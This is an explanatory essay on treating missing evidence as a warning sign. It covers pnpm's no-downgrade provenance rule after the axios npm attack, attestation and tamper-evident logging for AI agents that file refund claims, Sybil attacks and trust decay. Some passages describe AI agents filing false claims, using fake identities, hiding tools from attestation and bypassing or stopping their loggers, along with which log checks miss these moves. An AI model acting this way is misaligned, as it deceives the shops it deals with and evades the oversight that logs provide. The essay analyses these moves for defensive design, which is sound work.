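A rule against lost evidence already existed. The program pnpm, an alternative tool for installing packages from npm, gained an optional setting called "no-downgrade" in November 2025, which Kochan, in *pnpm 10.21*, announced. Sobol (2025), in *How We're Protecting Our Newsroom from npm Supply Chain Attacks*, lists the three levels of evidence that it uses. Ledger's *NPM package attestation verification* explains which releases it compares. Together they give the following procedure:

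1. Rank the evidence for the chosen release: 2 for trusted publishing, 1 for provenance alone and 0 for neither.
2. Collect every release of the same package with an earlier publication date, whatever its version number. Compare stable releases only with stable ones, and test releases only with test ones.
3. Find the highest rank among those earlier releases.
4. If the chosen release ranks lower, stop the whole installation. Otherwise continue.

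In symbols, pnpm blocks a release *v* if

rank(*v*) < max rank(*u*),

where *u* runs over all earlier releases in the same channel (stable or test).

Version 1.14.0 came out on 27 March with a rank of 2. By Ledger's description, the rule should have blocked both malicious versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, because they came out later and had a rank of 0. The 0.30.x line itself probably never had an attestation, but pnpm orders releases by date, so 1.14.0 counts as earlier than 0.30.4 despite its higher version number. According to Sobol, the rule would also have blocked the malicious releases in an August 2025 attack known as s1ngularity, because the attackers had stolen credentials but could not use the official build system.

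pnpm compares each release with the highest-ranked evidence from any earlier release, so one strong release sets the standard for every later one. If it compared each release only with the one just before it, an attacker could publish a harmless release without evidence, wait for users to accept it, and then publish a malicious one, also without evidence.

Users can exempt a package or a single version by name, an option added in the next minor release (Kochan, *pnpm 10.22*). They can also exempt releases older than a chosen age, which pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* recommends for old versions whose makers had no process for signing. The age exception is fairly safe because npm usually removes malicious releases within hours, but it would also exempt malware that nobody notices for a long time.

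Another tool added a check for lost provenance within about a week of the attack, according to release notes on SourceForge (2026). The npm registry could do more than any of these tools by refusing such releases before anyone installs them, or by turning off the weaker way of publishing altogether so that attackers cannot fall back on it. VentureBeat reports that npm plans to disable tokens by default for projects that use trusted publishing.

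### False alarms

Legitimate releases can also lose their evidence. A maintainer may publish an urgent fix by hand while the build system is down, or a new maintainer may not have set up provenance yet. *Trust policy downgrades*, from the documentation for aube, another package installer with the same rule, lists other causes: backports (fixes for older versions), shortcuts that skip the usual build, parallel version lines with different release processes, and registry mirrors that omit the evidence.

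A mirror can also cause the opposite error by leaving out the evidence for every release. The highest earlier rank is then 0, so the rule never blocks anything. A user who installs from such a mirror may believe the check is working, although it has no evidence to compare.

Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, documents a case in which the rule raised an alarm and stopped the installation of one of Ledger's own packages. The cause was a single lapse by the maintainer of undici-types, whom Ledger's developers had probably never dealt with. Ledger's package uses undici-types only indirectly, through ethers, which depends on @types/node, which depends on undici-types.

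By default, aube exempts 12 packages that have set off such alarms, including undici-types, the build tool vite and semver, which compares version numbers. If someone stole vite's publishing credentials and released a malicious version without evidence, aube's rule would not detect it. aube's documentation acknowledges that the inconsistent evidence weakens protection for all its users.

The rule may have raised a false alarm on axios's older line before the attack. Kurmi's account implies that an attested 1.x release came out before 0.30.3. If so, the rule would also have blocked 0.30.3, a legitimate release that fixed a serious security flaw. NewReleases' *npm axios 0.30.3* urges everyone on the 0.x line to upgrade immediately. A developer in a hurry might have exempted axios altogether and then received 0.30.4 without a warning. Exempting only 0.30.3 would have kept the protection. aube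 accordingly recommends using an older release that still has its evidence where possible, then exempting a single version, and exempting the whole package only if its releases are inconsistent by design.

Nobody seems to have measured how often the alarms are false. Sobol, whose team at the Seattle Times was testing the rule a few weeks after its release, did not yet know how often honest downgrades occur. Suppose, for illustration, that among packages with attested releases, one release in 500 loses its evidence innocently and one in 50,000 loses it because of an attack. About 1% of alarms would then be real. A release that triggers the alarm would be roughly 500 times more likely to involve an attack than a random release from these packages. That justifies an investigation, but most investigations would lead to a careless maintainer.

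Such an investigation can be quick. aube advises users to compare a release's publisher, source tag and contents with those of the last trusted release. For axios 1.14.1, this comparison would have revealed a new email address, a missing tag and a dependency that no axios code used.

### What the rule cannot detect

The rule can't check a package's first release because there is no earlier release to compare it with. An attacker can also publish any number of releases of a malicious package without triggering the rule, as long as none of them ever had any evidence. This was probably the case for plain-crypto-js, which contained the malware and came from a throwaway account. If a developer had installed it directly, the rule would most likely have let it through. The rule protected axios users only because earlier axios releases had stronger evidence than the malicious one.

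Other defences do not depend on a record. pnpm now waits 24 hours by default before installing a new release, and it runs installation scripts only if the user has allowed them. Either measure would have stopped plain-crypto-js on 31 March. The delay would also have protected users from the two other attacks Sobol describes, which lasted about 2.5 and 12 hours.

The no-downgrade rule also cannot detect a malicious release with a valid attestation, because it gives such a release the highest possible rank. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* describes a June 2026 campaign that produced such releases. The attackers created a new branch (a separate line of development) in a project's repository and added their own release workflow to it. GitHub ran the workflow as part of the real project, and npm accepted the result as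 a trusted release with valid provenance. The attestation correctly identified the project's repository as the source of the build, but the maintainers had not approved the code.

A project can block this route by allowing releases only from its main branch. But the same campaign also used stolen credentials to change main branches directly, which this restriction alone does not stop. Requiring a second reviewer would help, as long as the attacker cannot remove the requirement or approve their own release.

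Adventures in Nodeland, whose author was himself a target of the campaign against Saayman, similarly argues that provenance cannot show whether a maintainer controls his own computer, and that it would have made the malicious axios release look more credible. This is wrong about what happened, because the malicious releases had no provenance and its absence was a clear warning. But it largely predicted what attackers would do next. Someone who controls a maintainer's computer can often change the source code and start the official build, and the June attackers did much the same within three months. If more installers adopt the no-downgrade rule, attackers will have more reason to use the official build. The rule would still be worth having, since an attack through the repository leaves a public change that other people can notice.

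### Downgrades by AI agents

The same approach could work for agents whose operators have always signed. Suppose a returns company's agent has sent the shop 1,000 refund claims, all signed with Web Bot Auth, and an unsigned claim now arrives in the company's name. By the earlier estimate, the missing signature could have a likelihood ratio of up to about 1,000. The shop could record the strongest evidence each operator has supplied and hold any claim that arrives with weaker evidence. As with npm releases, the lapse may be innocent, so the shop should ask for a signature before it refuses the claim. Only the company's real agent can supply one, and it can usually do so in seconds.

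But the comparison works only if the claim names the company. The axios attackers had to publish under the name "axios" to reach axios's users. A refund thief doesn't need the returns company's name and can leave it out along with the signature. The shop should therefore also base its expectations on something the thief does need, such as the customer's account. If the last ten claims on an account all came through a signed agent, the shop should look more closely at an unsigned one, whatever name it gives.

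The shop also has to decide how long an expectation lasts. Under a rule like pnpm's, a company that signed once and later stopped signing would set off an alarm with every claim. The shop could let expectations expire, as browsers do, or let the company cancel them in a signed message. It should not accept an unsigned cancellation, since an impostor could send one.

An agent can also leave unfavourable parts out of its attestation. Suppose its report shows an unmodified model from a well-known developer but omits the agent's tools. If one of those tools returns false delivery records, the unmodified model will file false refund claims. Similarly, in the axios attack, the library's own code was untouched and the harm came from a dependency.

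The shop can prevent this by deciding in advance which parts a report must cover and using the lowest score as the result. On pnpm's scale, an agent with a 2 for its model and a 0 for its tools would get a 0, not an average of 1. The shop or its verifier has to choose the list of parts, because an agent would leave out whatever it wanted to hide. Missing evidence about tools can still have an innocent explanation, particularly if other companies run the tools. It is harder to explain if the tools run on the same machine as software that the agent did attest.

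An agent that poses as a person avoids all these expectations, because shops do not expect customers to sign their web requests. AI agents used fake identities in runs by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. The shop could try to detect such agents, but it can also make the disguise less useful by asking everyone who makes the same request for the same proof. If every refund above $50 requires a reply from the email address on the order, a thief's agent gains nothing by posing as a human unless the thief controls that mailbox.

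### Blocking an honest agent's evidence

If a shop fails closed, refusing every claim it cannot verify, an attacker can use the rule to shut out honest agents. A rival of the returns company could flood the verifier with traffic until it stops answering, or interfere with the connection so that signatures arrive damaged. The shop would then turn the company's agent away. The shop could instead fail open and accept claims it cannot verify, but attackers could then get around its check. Browser makers faced the same choice when deciding how to check for revoked certificates. If browsers had blocked a website whenever they could not complete the check, anyone who could disable a certificate issuer's server could have blocked every website that relied on it.

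Stored evidence makes this attack harder. A shop that keeps a copy of the returns company's public key can check signatures even when the company's website is down. The shop can also check hardware reports during an outage if it uses the passport model, because the agent already carries its report. In the background-check model, the shop has to contact the verifier during the request, so even a short outage blocks every agent.

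If a report is valid for *L* hours and an agent renews it every *R* hours, the agent has at least *L* − *R* hours left when an outage begins. With reports that last 24 hours and renewal every 6 hours, an attacker would have to keep the verifier down for more than 18 hours to make the shop refuse any honest agent. However, an agent whose software somebody has altered can keep using its old, favourable report for up to 24 hours. Reports that expire sooner reduce that risk but make outages more harmful.

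An attacker can also create a false expectation. Suppose he takes over the returns company's website for an hour and publishes a promise that all its agents sign their requests. If some of them do not, shops that remember the promise will refuse those agents even after the company has recovered its website. The same thing happens without malice in Bush's routing example, where a provider's new authorisation makes its customers' routes invalid. Shops could limit the damage by waiting until a new promise has been up for several days before acting on it. An attacker who controls the website for an hour could not keep the promise up that long, and an honest company would lose only a few days of protection.

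The shop can use its logs to help distinguish an attack on the verifier from one on a particular company. If reports from hundreds of unrelated agents fail in the same minute, the verifier or the network is probably at fault, and the failures are almost no evidence about any one agent. If only the returns company's signatures fail, somebody may be interfering with its traffic, or the company may have made a mistake with its keys. The shop can find out which by contacting the company at an address it already has on file, since an attacker who can alter the agent's messages could also alter any contact details in them.

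## New identities and gaps in an agent's record

Even if an agent signs every request, the shop may have little evidence of how it behaves. The agent may be new to the shop and have no record, or its record may have gaps, such as an hour missing from a log.

A blank record is a risk because it may not belong to a newcomer. An operator can whitewash, which means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Web Bot Auth does not stop an operator from swapping one address for another, and Meunier and Major leave each site to decide how agents build up trust. Honest agents can lose their records too. If the shop cannot obtain the address where an agent publishes its keys, it can identify the agent only by the key itself, so it will not recognise the agent after a routine change of key.

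### Why newcomers pay when identities are free

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) argues that where people can freely take new identities, strangers have to accept worse treatment than established members, because otherwise cheats will keep returning under new names. Its model is a game with many rounds. In each round, the players meet in random pairs, and each either acts honestly or cheats.

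| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player is honest | Player gets 1 | Player gets −1 |
| Player cheats | Player gets 2 | Player gets 0 |

After each round, a share α of the players leaves for good and the same number of new players arrives. Everybody can look up what each name has done. But a player can take a new name at any time, and nobody can then distinguish that player from a new arrival.

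Suppose first that names are permanent and α is 0.1, so players stay for ten rounds on average. Everyone is honest, except towards a player who broke this rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next round if he is still in the game. The expected loss is 0.9 × 2, or 1.8 points, which is more than he gains by cheating.

If names are free, the same player can cheat, take a new name and meet honest partners again, since they are honest with newcomers. Friedman and Resnick restore the penalty by making newcomers pay dues. A newcomer is honest with established players, but they cheat him in a share *q* of all rounds, which a public random signal selects. Somebody who cheats still gains 1 point, but he then has to start again as a newcomer. If he is still in the game and dues apply in that round, he loses 2 points when he meets an established player.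 He loses 1 point when he meets another newcomer, because he can no longer collect dues from him. In a large population where mistakes are rare, the expected loss is about

(1 − α) × *q* × [2(1 − α) + α] = (1 − α)(2 − α)*q*

This has to be at least 1. With α = 0.1, *q* must be at least 1/(0.9 × 1.9), or about 58%.

Nobody now gains by cheating and changing names, but established players still cheat newcomers. This lowers the average payoff per round to 1 − α/(2 − α), which is 0.947 points if α is 0.1 and 0.857 if α is 0.25, compared with 1 point if everyone were always honest.

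Friedman and Resnick prove that if names are free, the population is large and players sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching) does noticeably better than charging newcomers dues. Established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers that they don't want to start again under a new name. Dues are the least wasteful way to create that difference, because the established player gains half of what the newcomer loses. Limiting newcomers to small deals at first would waste more, because nobody would receive what they gave up. The players could also charge dues only after rounds in which somebody cheated, but in a large population somebody cheats by mistake in almost every round, so dues would still be charged almost every time.

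The argument does not assume that newcomers are dishonest. In the game they are the same as everyone else, and the dues exist to deter established players from cheating and starting again. Unlike the reasoning with likelihood ratios, this means a shop might be right to give new agents worse terms even if it finds that they make false claims no more often than old ones, because the low rate may depend on those terms.

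*The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* supports the argument with a model in which successful strategies spread. In this model, tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, withstands whitewashers only if new identities cost enough. Players who judge others by reputation and seldom cooperate with strangers can also defeat whitewashers, but those who often cooperate with strangers cannot.

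The dues also require fairly detailed records. A list of each player's own moves would not be enough, because cheating a newcomer when dues apply follows the rules, while cheating an established player in good standing breaks them. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, find more generally that records support a smaller range of behaviour if they can depend only on a player's own actions. A note that an AI agent abandoned a purchase means little unless the record also shows whether the seller had raised the price.

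The players can rely only on past behaviour, but the shop can also inspect returned items. If it inspects every item before it pays, a new name does not help a thief, and an honest newcomer only has to wait. The argument matters more for claims that the shop cannot check in time, such as a claim that a parcel never arrived, if the carrier keeps poor records.

### One operator with many identities

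An operator can also use many identities at once. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, shows that a large system can't prevent this in practice without a central authority that vouches for identities. Such a system might test whether two agents are really different by giving both a task that one computer could not do twice in the time allowed. Douceur proves four limits on this approach:

- An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as at least 50 participants.
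- If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can use the same computer for each, so the number of false identities has no limit.
- If *q* existing members can vouch for a new one, *q* attackers can introduce as many false members as they like. A smaller group can do the same if its computers are powerful enough.
- If members do not coordinate when they run their tests, even a weak attacker can get different groups to vouch for different identities. With 1,000 honest members and *q* = 10, he can obtain 100.

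The shop therefore can't assume that ten agents with ten addresses have ten operators. If it risks up to $50 on each new agent, an operator with 100 identities can take $5,000. Favourable reports from other agents have the same weakness, since one operator may have written them all. Web Bot Auth does rely on the domain name system as an authority of sorts, but registrars will sell one customer any number of domains.

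### What the remedies cost a newcomer

The shop can make new identities more expensive or harder to obtain, but every method also costs honest newcomers something.

| Remedy | Cost to an honest newcomer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | The fee, even if the agent makes only one claim | Rich cheats can afford it |
| Deposit | Money tied up, and the risk of losing it by mistake | Somebody has to judge who cheated |
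| Sponsor | A fee or the right contacts | False sponsors can vouch for false agents |
| Low initial limits | Delay and lost business | Many small frauds can add up |
| One identifier per person or company | An identity check, and no fresh start after a mistake | People can borrow or steal identities |

To deter a single false claim, a deposit has to exceed the gain from fraud divided by the chance of detection. If a false claim brings in $200 and the shop detects half of such claims, the deposit must be more than $400. At 5% interest, tying up that money costs an honest operator about $20 a year, which a large company would hardly notice but a hobbyist might. A fee is simpler because nobody has to decide whether to return it. But Friedman and Resnick point out that the best fee will often exclude some poor newcomers and still not deter the richest cheats. A third party should probably hold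 any deposit, because otherwise the shop would be judging disputes in which it stood to keep the money.

Sponsorship works best if the sponsor is financially liable for the newcomer's false claims. Without that liability, a stranger's recommendation is worth little, as Douceur's result on vouching shows. But a developer without business contacts may be unable to find a sponsor, even for a fee.

A low limit on unchecked payments deters fraud only if it is below the cost of a new identity. If a domain costs $10 and the shop pays new agents up to $40 without a check, a thief can make $30 from each domain. The shop could also cap its total daily payments to new agents, but then a thief could use up the allowance and leave honest newcomers with nothing.

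Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity and certifies one new public key for each field of activity, such as refund claims. The applicant mathematically disguises the key before sending it, so the intermediary signs it without seeing it, as someone could sign a letter through carbon paper in a sealed envelope. The applicant then removes the disguise. A shop can see that this person has only one such identifier, but neither the shop nor the intermediary can tell from the certificate whose it is. The intermediary might still guess the owner if the applicant uses the identifier immediately.

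This remedy avoids the dues, but the checks are expensive. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that somebody usually has to make them by hand or in person, and that the authority also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities. It is also hard to decide how much activity one identifier should cover. If it covers all online shopping, a bad record follows its holder to every shop, but the identifier also links purchases the holder would rather keep separate. For AI agents, the identifier should belong to the person or company responsible for them, because one company can start thousands of copies of the same agent in a minute.

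### Trust that decays without fresh evidence

An old record may no longer describe an agent, since its operator could have replaced the model or rewritten the prompt. Pelto (2026), in *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, proposes a system in which trust falls unless new evidence arrives. It is an individual's proposal to the IETF and not a standard, and the April version was due to expire on 6 October 2026. Under the proposal, independent services scan samples of an agent's output and sign reports on them. Anyone who deals with the agent uses these reports to calculate a trust score *T* between 0 and 1. Between reports, the score decays:

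T(t) = T(t₀) × e^(−λ(t − t₀))

Here t₀ is the time of the last update and λ is the decay rate. The default base rate is 0.001 per second, which halves trust in about 12 minutes. An agent with a perfect score drops below 0.7, the threshold for "trusted", after 6 minutes. After about 15 minutes it drops below 0.4 and enters quarantine. To leave quarantine, it has to pass an entrance test and then spend at least two hours on probation.

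Pelto also halves the score and doubles the decay rate of an agent that misses too many scans. An agent must also send a heartbeat, a short signed message that shows it is still running, at least every two minutes, and becomes "suspect" after five minutes without one. An operator can announce maintenance, but by default this excuses missing heartbeats for at most an hour.

With these defaults, a shopping agent on a laptop would be in quarantine every morning. Frequent scans might not prevent this. A clean report adds at most 0.05 to the score, so an agent with one clean report every five minutes would settle at no more than 0.05/(1 − e^(−0.3)), or 0.19. It would need about one report a minute to stay above 0.7. Pelto provides for slower decay where agents are seldom active but gives no rates. The draft also says that scores without a tested baseline must not be the only reason for denying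 service, which is hard to reconcile with automatic quarantine.

The two-hour probation is a form of dues, but an operator can put many identities through it at once. Pelto argues that a thousand new agents would have little influence because the protocol caps their trust and discounts their reports. That is true during probation, but afterwards the defence depends on the cost of the tests, a limit on how many agents can apply from one network address, and a check for agents with suspiciously similar results.

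A more basic problem is that decay towards zero eventually gives an unobserved agent the same low trust as a harmful one. The shop could instead give old evidence less weight, so that trust returns to the base rate. Suppose the base rate is 0.9, and one agent has made 98 honest claims and another 98 false ones. In subjective logic, their expected trust is 0.998 and 0.018. If the shop later counts each old claim as a tenth of a claim, the values become 0.98 and 0.15. The honest agent loses little by staying away, but a dishonest agent could regain some trust just by waiting. The shop should therefore let bad evidence fade more slowly than good evidence.

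The shop can also consider what may have changed while the agent was away. A company that handles Christmas returns may be inactive for most of the year. If its agent comes back in January with a hardware report that shows the same software build, the old record is still fairly informative. A new model or set of tools would be a better reason to reduce trust than a long absence.

### Making missing log entries visible

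Suppose the customer's parcel did arrive, but the refund agent claims that it did not. The agent's log has five entries.

| Entry | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | Customer asks for a refund |
| 2 | 10:01 | Agent looks up the parcel, which the carrier lists as delivered |
| 3 | 10:02 | Agent drafts a claim that the parcel never arrived |
| 4 | 10:03 | Customer approves the claim |
| 5 | 10:04 | Agent sends the claim to the shop |

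The operator wants to hide entry 2. Sequence numbers make a simple deletion visible, because the log jumps from 1 to 3. In a hash-chained log, each entry also contains a hash of the one before. If the operator deletes or edits entry 2, the hash in entry 3 no longer matches the entry before it. The logger could also send the shop regular signed heartbeats. Pelto's heartbeats contain a time and their own running number but nothing about the log, so they would reveal only an interruption. They would be more useful if each included the number and hash of the latest log entry.

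In every row of the table except the last two, the shop receives a heartbeat at 10:05 and the operator tampers with the log afterwards.

| What happens | Sequence numbers | Hash chain | Plain heartbeats | Hash chain plus its latest hash in each heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator deletes entry 2 | Detected | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| Operator changes "delivered" to "lost" | Missed | Detected | Missed | Detected |
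| Operator deletes entry 2, renumbers the rest and recalculates the hashes | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Operator deletes entries 4 and 5 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Logger stops after entry 3 | Missed | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Agent looks up the parcel with a tool that bypasses the logger | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A hash chain alone does not stop an operator from rebuilding the whole log, but somebody else who has a copy of a later hash can detect the change because the rebuilt log will not match it. The operator can still change an entry before the next heartbeat, so a two-minute interval leaves up to two minutes for tampering.

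Signing the entries does not solve this if the operator holds the key, since he can sign the new version too, but a second party's signature helps. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) studies chains of signed records that show which company's agent passed a task to which other agent. While the keys are secret, a verifier can detect if somebody removes a record from the middle, changes an earlier one or moves one to another chain. Each record also states how many should precede it, so the verifier can tell if the beginning of the chain is missing. But somebody who steals one company's key can falsely claim that another company gave that company a task. Liu and Yu prevent this by requiring both companies to sign the record of each handover. In the refund case, the shop could similarly countersign entry 5 and keep a copy, so the operator could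 not remove it unnoticed.

Adding the evidence took little extra time. In Liu and Yu's 30 test tasks, the average rose from 771 to 813 milliseconds, although this was a local test with one simple workflow. A greater limitation is their design's dependence on a registry that admits only approved companies. They state that the design does not protect an open system in which attackers can register themselves, so identities that attackers can create freely are a problem here too.

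None of these methods detects the lookup in the last row, because the log never contained it. An intact log can still omit actions, and Brömme warns that the agent under investigation may be the one reporting its actions. The shop needs a source outside the log, such as the carrier's record of who looked up the parcel. The evidence is also weaker if the operator controls the agent, the logger and the keys, even when every hash matches.

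Current tools seem to offer little protection of this kind. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what AI agents do. The descriptions of the logging and provenance systems they examined did not report tamper-evidence, signing or attestation for the records, so anyone who relies on such a record has to trust the party that holds it. The survey is a curated selection, and published descriptions may leave out some protections, so this is evidence of low coverage but does not prove that no system has them. Wang and colleagues also warn that an agent's stated reasons are only its own report, not a record of the computation behind its output. If the refund agent writes in its log that it overlooked the delivery record, signing the log would not show that this explanation is true.

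### When a gap should count against the operator

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) addresses a similar question in American courts. It applies when a party did not take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information it should have kept for a lawsuit, and the lost information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm. The court may presume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, which is called an adverse inference, only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. Negligence is not enough, and the committee that drafted the rule reasoned that carelessly lost evidence may have favoured either side.

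Suppose the returns company's logger ran out of disk space at 9:30 and recorded nothing for an hour. The gap covers the disputed claim at 10:04, but also the work of 300 other agents. It began before the customer asked for a refund, and the logger's heartbeats stopped at the same time. Nothing suggests intent, so a court should not presume that the missing entries were unfavourable. The rule may not even apply, because it concerns stored information that somebody lost, and these entries never existed. The shop should likewise treat the gap as close to neutral and decide the claim on the carrier's records.

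Now suppose that only this agent's log is incomplete, and that it ends at 10:03, a minute before the disputed claim. If the logger fails at random once every 1,000 hours, the chance that it fails in any given minute is 1 in 60,000. If operators cut off their logs at this point in 1 of every 1,000 disputes, a deliberate cut is about 60 times as likely as a random failure. But sending a claim may itself overload the logger. If that happens with 1 in every 1,000 claims, an accident is about as likely as a deliberate cut. The shop could test this by checking whether the logger also fails before claims that nobody disputes.

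A court could treat the timing as evidence of intent, but it would have to ask when the entries disappeared and who removed them. Deleting them after the shop complained would suggest intent much more strongly than losing them at 10:04, when nobody expected a lawsuit. The agent might have stopped the logger itself, for example to free memory for its task. The rule concerns the intent of a party to the lawsuit, and its text does not address software that acts without instructions. An operator who configured the agent to stop logging before every claim would be easier to hold responsible.

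The shop can't compel the company to produce documents or its staff to answer questions, as a court can. If it excused every gap until it could prove intent, dishonest operators would have a good reason to get rid of their logs. In Friedman and Resnick's game, a player who loses his name by accident has to accept a newcomer's worse treatment again, because nobody can tell him from a cheat. The shop can often tell a general logging failure from a selective one, so treating every crashed logger that way would be harsh.

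A reasonable compromise is for the shop to treat a claim with a suspicious gap as unsupported instead of false. The operator would have to prove the claim another way, but the shop would not record the gap as fraud. This is closer to the milder measures under Rule 37(e) than to an adverse inference. If the same operator's logs repeatedly end just before disputed claims, there is stronger evidence of intent, though the shop should first rule out a single software fault as the cause of all the gaps.

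## What suspicion of silence costs honest agents

The strictest response to missing evidence is to refuse every agent that lacks an attestation. Suppose a million agents send refund claims to a large marketplace, and 10,000 of them (1%) are harmful and have no attestation. To stop those 10,000, the marketplace would refuse 940,500 honest agents if 5% of honest agents had attestations, and 49,500 if 95% did.

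Two measures describe these errors:

false positive rate = honest agents refused / all honest agents

share of refusals that are mistaken = honest agents refused / all agents refused

| Coverage | Honest agents refused | False positive rate | Share of refusals that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 940,500 | 95% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 495,000 | 50% | 98.0% |
| 95% | 49,500 | 5% | 83.2% |
| 99% | 9,900 | 1% | 49.7% |

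At 95% coverage, the developer of an honest agent faces a 5% risk that the marketplace will refuse it, which is the false positive rate. An employee reading a complaint about a refusal needs a different figure, the share of refusals that are mistaken, and should expect about five in six refused agents to be honest. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that the rule accepts 95% of honest agents, even though most of its refusals are mistakes.

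The two figures differ so much because harmful agents are rare. If half of the million agents were harmful, the false positive rate at 95% coverage would still be 5%, but only 4.8% of refusals would be mistaken. The rule also gets worse if harmful agents learn to attest. If half of the 10,000 did, the marketplace would still refuse 49,500 honest agents but stop only 5,000 harmful ones. That is about ten honest agents refused for each harmful one stopped, up from about five.

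### Which agents the rule refuses

The false positive rate can be 5% overall but much higher for some groups. Suppose large vendors run 95% of honest agents and 99% of those agents attest, while only 19% of other honest agents do. Overall coverage is still 95%, but the rule refuses 1% of the large vendors' honest agents and 81% of the others. Those others make up 5% of honest agents but account for 40,095 of the 49,500 mistaken refusals.

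Small developers are likely to be in that group, because they may have no one to manage keys or negotiate with verifiers. So are people who run open-source agents on their own computers. They can change the software, and a changed build no longer matches any reference value, even if the change fixes a security flaw.

Privacy tools also remove the signals that websites use to recognise visitors. People who browse in a private window or through a VPN (a service that hides a user's network address) encounter registration walls, block pages and repeated CAPTCHAs, according to *Pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla adds that many websites cannot tell an agent working for one person from a bot sending abusive requests in bulk, so they block both.

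Refusal can be especially harmful to people who use agents as assistive technology. Most customers whose refund agent fails can fill in the form themselves in a few minutes, but someone who is blind or cannot use a mouse may be unable to if the form is badly designed, and might lose the refund. Such an agent is hard to tell apart from a bot, since both read pages and press buttons for somebody else. A participant raised assistive technology at a meeting of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. Philipp Pfeiffenberger of Google replied that it was critical but was also the first way to automate a browser, according to the minutes, *Fighting Fraud without Fingerprinting* (W3C, 2023).

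### Tor users and alternative Android systems

Websites made similar mistakes before AI agents became common. The Tor network hides its users' addresses by sending their traffic through three volunteer-run computers. A website sees only the address of the last one, the exit node, which many people share. Some of these people send spam or attack websites, while others are avoiding censorship or surveillance.

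Khattak, Fifield and colleagues, in *Do You See What I See?* (2016), measured how websites treat Tor users. They tried to connect to nearly every IPv4 address, both through Tor and from ordinary computers. At least 1.3 million addresses blocked connections through Tor that they would otherwise have accepted. At least 3.67% of the 1,000 most popular websites blocked Tor users from their home pages or gave them worse service there.

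The researchers then analysed 1.7 million pairs of downloads, in which volunteers requested the same page with and without Tor within a few seconds. The Tor request alone failed in 6.8% of pairs, and the ordinary request alone failed in 1.8%. Some websites were much stricter. Change.org, a petition site, blocked 73% of requests through Tor and 1% of the others.

Some websites blocked Tor deliberately. Others used automated systems that blocked an exit node's address after abuse came from it, which also blocked every honest person using that node. Khattak and colleagues call this fate-sharing. AI agents on a shared cloud platform have the same problem, because one customer's fraud can lead a shop to block the platform's address or signature for everyone.

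Testing only home pages also understates the effect. Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking*, studied 500 popular websites. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes tools for avoiding censorship, 20.0% of front-page loads showed discrimination against Tor users, rising to 24.6% when the researchers also tried to log in. These percentages are not comparable with the earlier 3.67%, which is a share of websites. Singh and colleagues also found that most attacks through Tor produced a lot of traffic, so websites might be able to stop them by detecting high volumes instead of blocking everyone whose address is hidden.

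Android phones are a closer parallel because the missing evidence there is an attestation. An app can use Google's Play Integrity service to check whether it is running on a device that Google has certified. GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for privacy and security, lacks this certification, and some banking and payment apps won't run on it. In 2025, Google began requiring hardware-backed evidence for the service's main verdicts on phones with Android 13 or later, which makes it harder for an uncertified system to pass as a certified one.

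The standard device check tests whether a phone is certified, not how secure it is. A certified phone that has had no security updates for two years can still pass, while a fully updated phone running GrapheneOS fails. An app's developer can make an exception by checking the phone's hardware attestation against keys that GrapheneOS publishes, but many developers have little reason to do this extra work for a small number of customers.

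### Web Environment Integrity and the holdback

Four Google employees proposed a similar check for websites in *Web Environment Integrity Explainer* (Wiser, Benko and colleagues, 2023), which names Play Integrity as one of its models. A web page would ask an attester, normally part of the operating system, for a signed token tied to a particular request. The browser would pass the token to the website's server, which would check the signature and decide whether to trust that attester.

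The token would have contained at least the attester's name and a verdict on whether the device was trustworthy. Wiser and colleagues had not decided whether it should also name the browser or help websites limit requests from one device. They ruled out a unique device number, which websites could have used to track people. The verdict would not have shown whether a person or a program was operating the browser. They wrote that a modified browser could still request an attestation.

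Critics mainly worried about browsers and systems that could not obtain a token. *WEI?*, an article by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, predicted that some websites would block everyone without an "approved" operating system and browser, and that new browsers would find it harder to enter the market. Wiser and colleagues recognised the danger themselves. They wanted to require attesters to serve every browser that met baseline conditions, but this would not have stopped a website from rejecting a whole operating system.

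They therefore suggested a holdback. For a small percentage of pairs of browser and website, the system would withhold the attestation and behave like a device that did not support it. The website could not tell a held-back browser from an unsupported one, so if it refused every browser without an attestation, it would lose some customers who used the most popular products.

If *a* is the share of honest visitors who could attest and *h* is the holdback, the share of honest visitors without an attestation is

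1 − *a*(1 − *h*)

The probability that an honest visitor has no attestation is at least the holdback rate *h*, so the likelihood ratio of a missing attestation is at most 1/*h*. With a 10% holdback, the limit is 10, however many honest visitors have supported devices.

Suppose 1% of a website's million visitors are harmful and never attest, and 99% of the honest visitors could attest. Without a holdback, a rule that refuses everyone without an attestation turns away 9,900 honest visitors. With a 10% holdback, it turns away 107,910, and the probability that a visitor without an attestation is harmful falls from 50.3% to 8.5%. The website would have a strong commercial reason not to use the rule.

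Wiser and colleagues proposed that the holdback should cover many requests over a significant period. If the system decided afresh for each request, a website could get around the holdback by asking again. With a 10% holdback, the chance of a supported browser staying silent three times in a row would be only 1 in 1,000.

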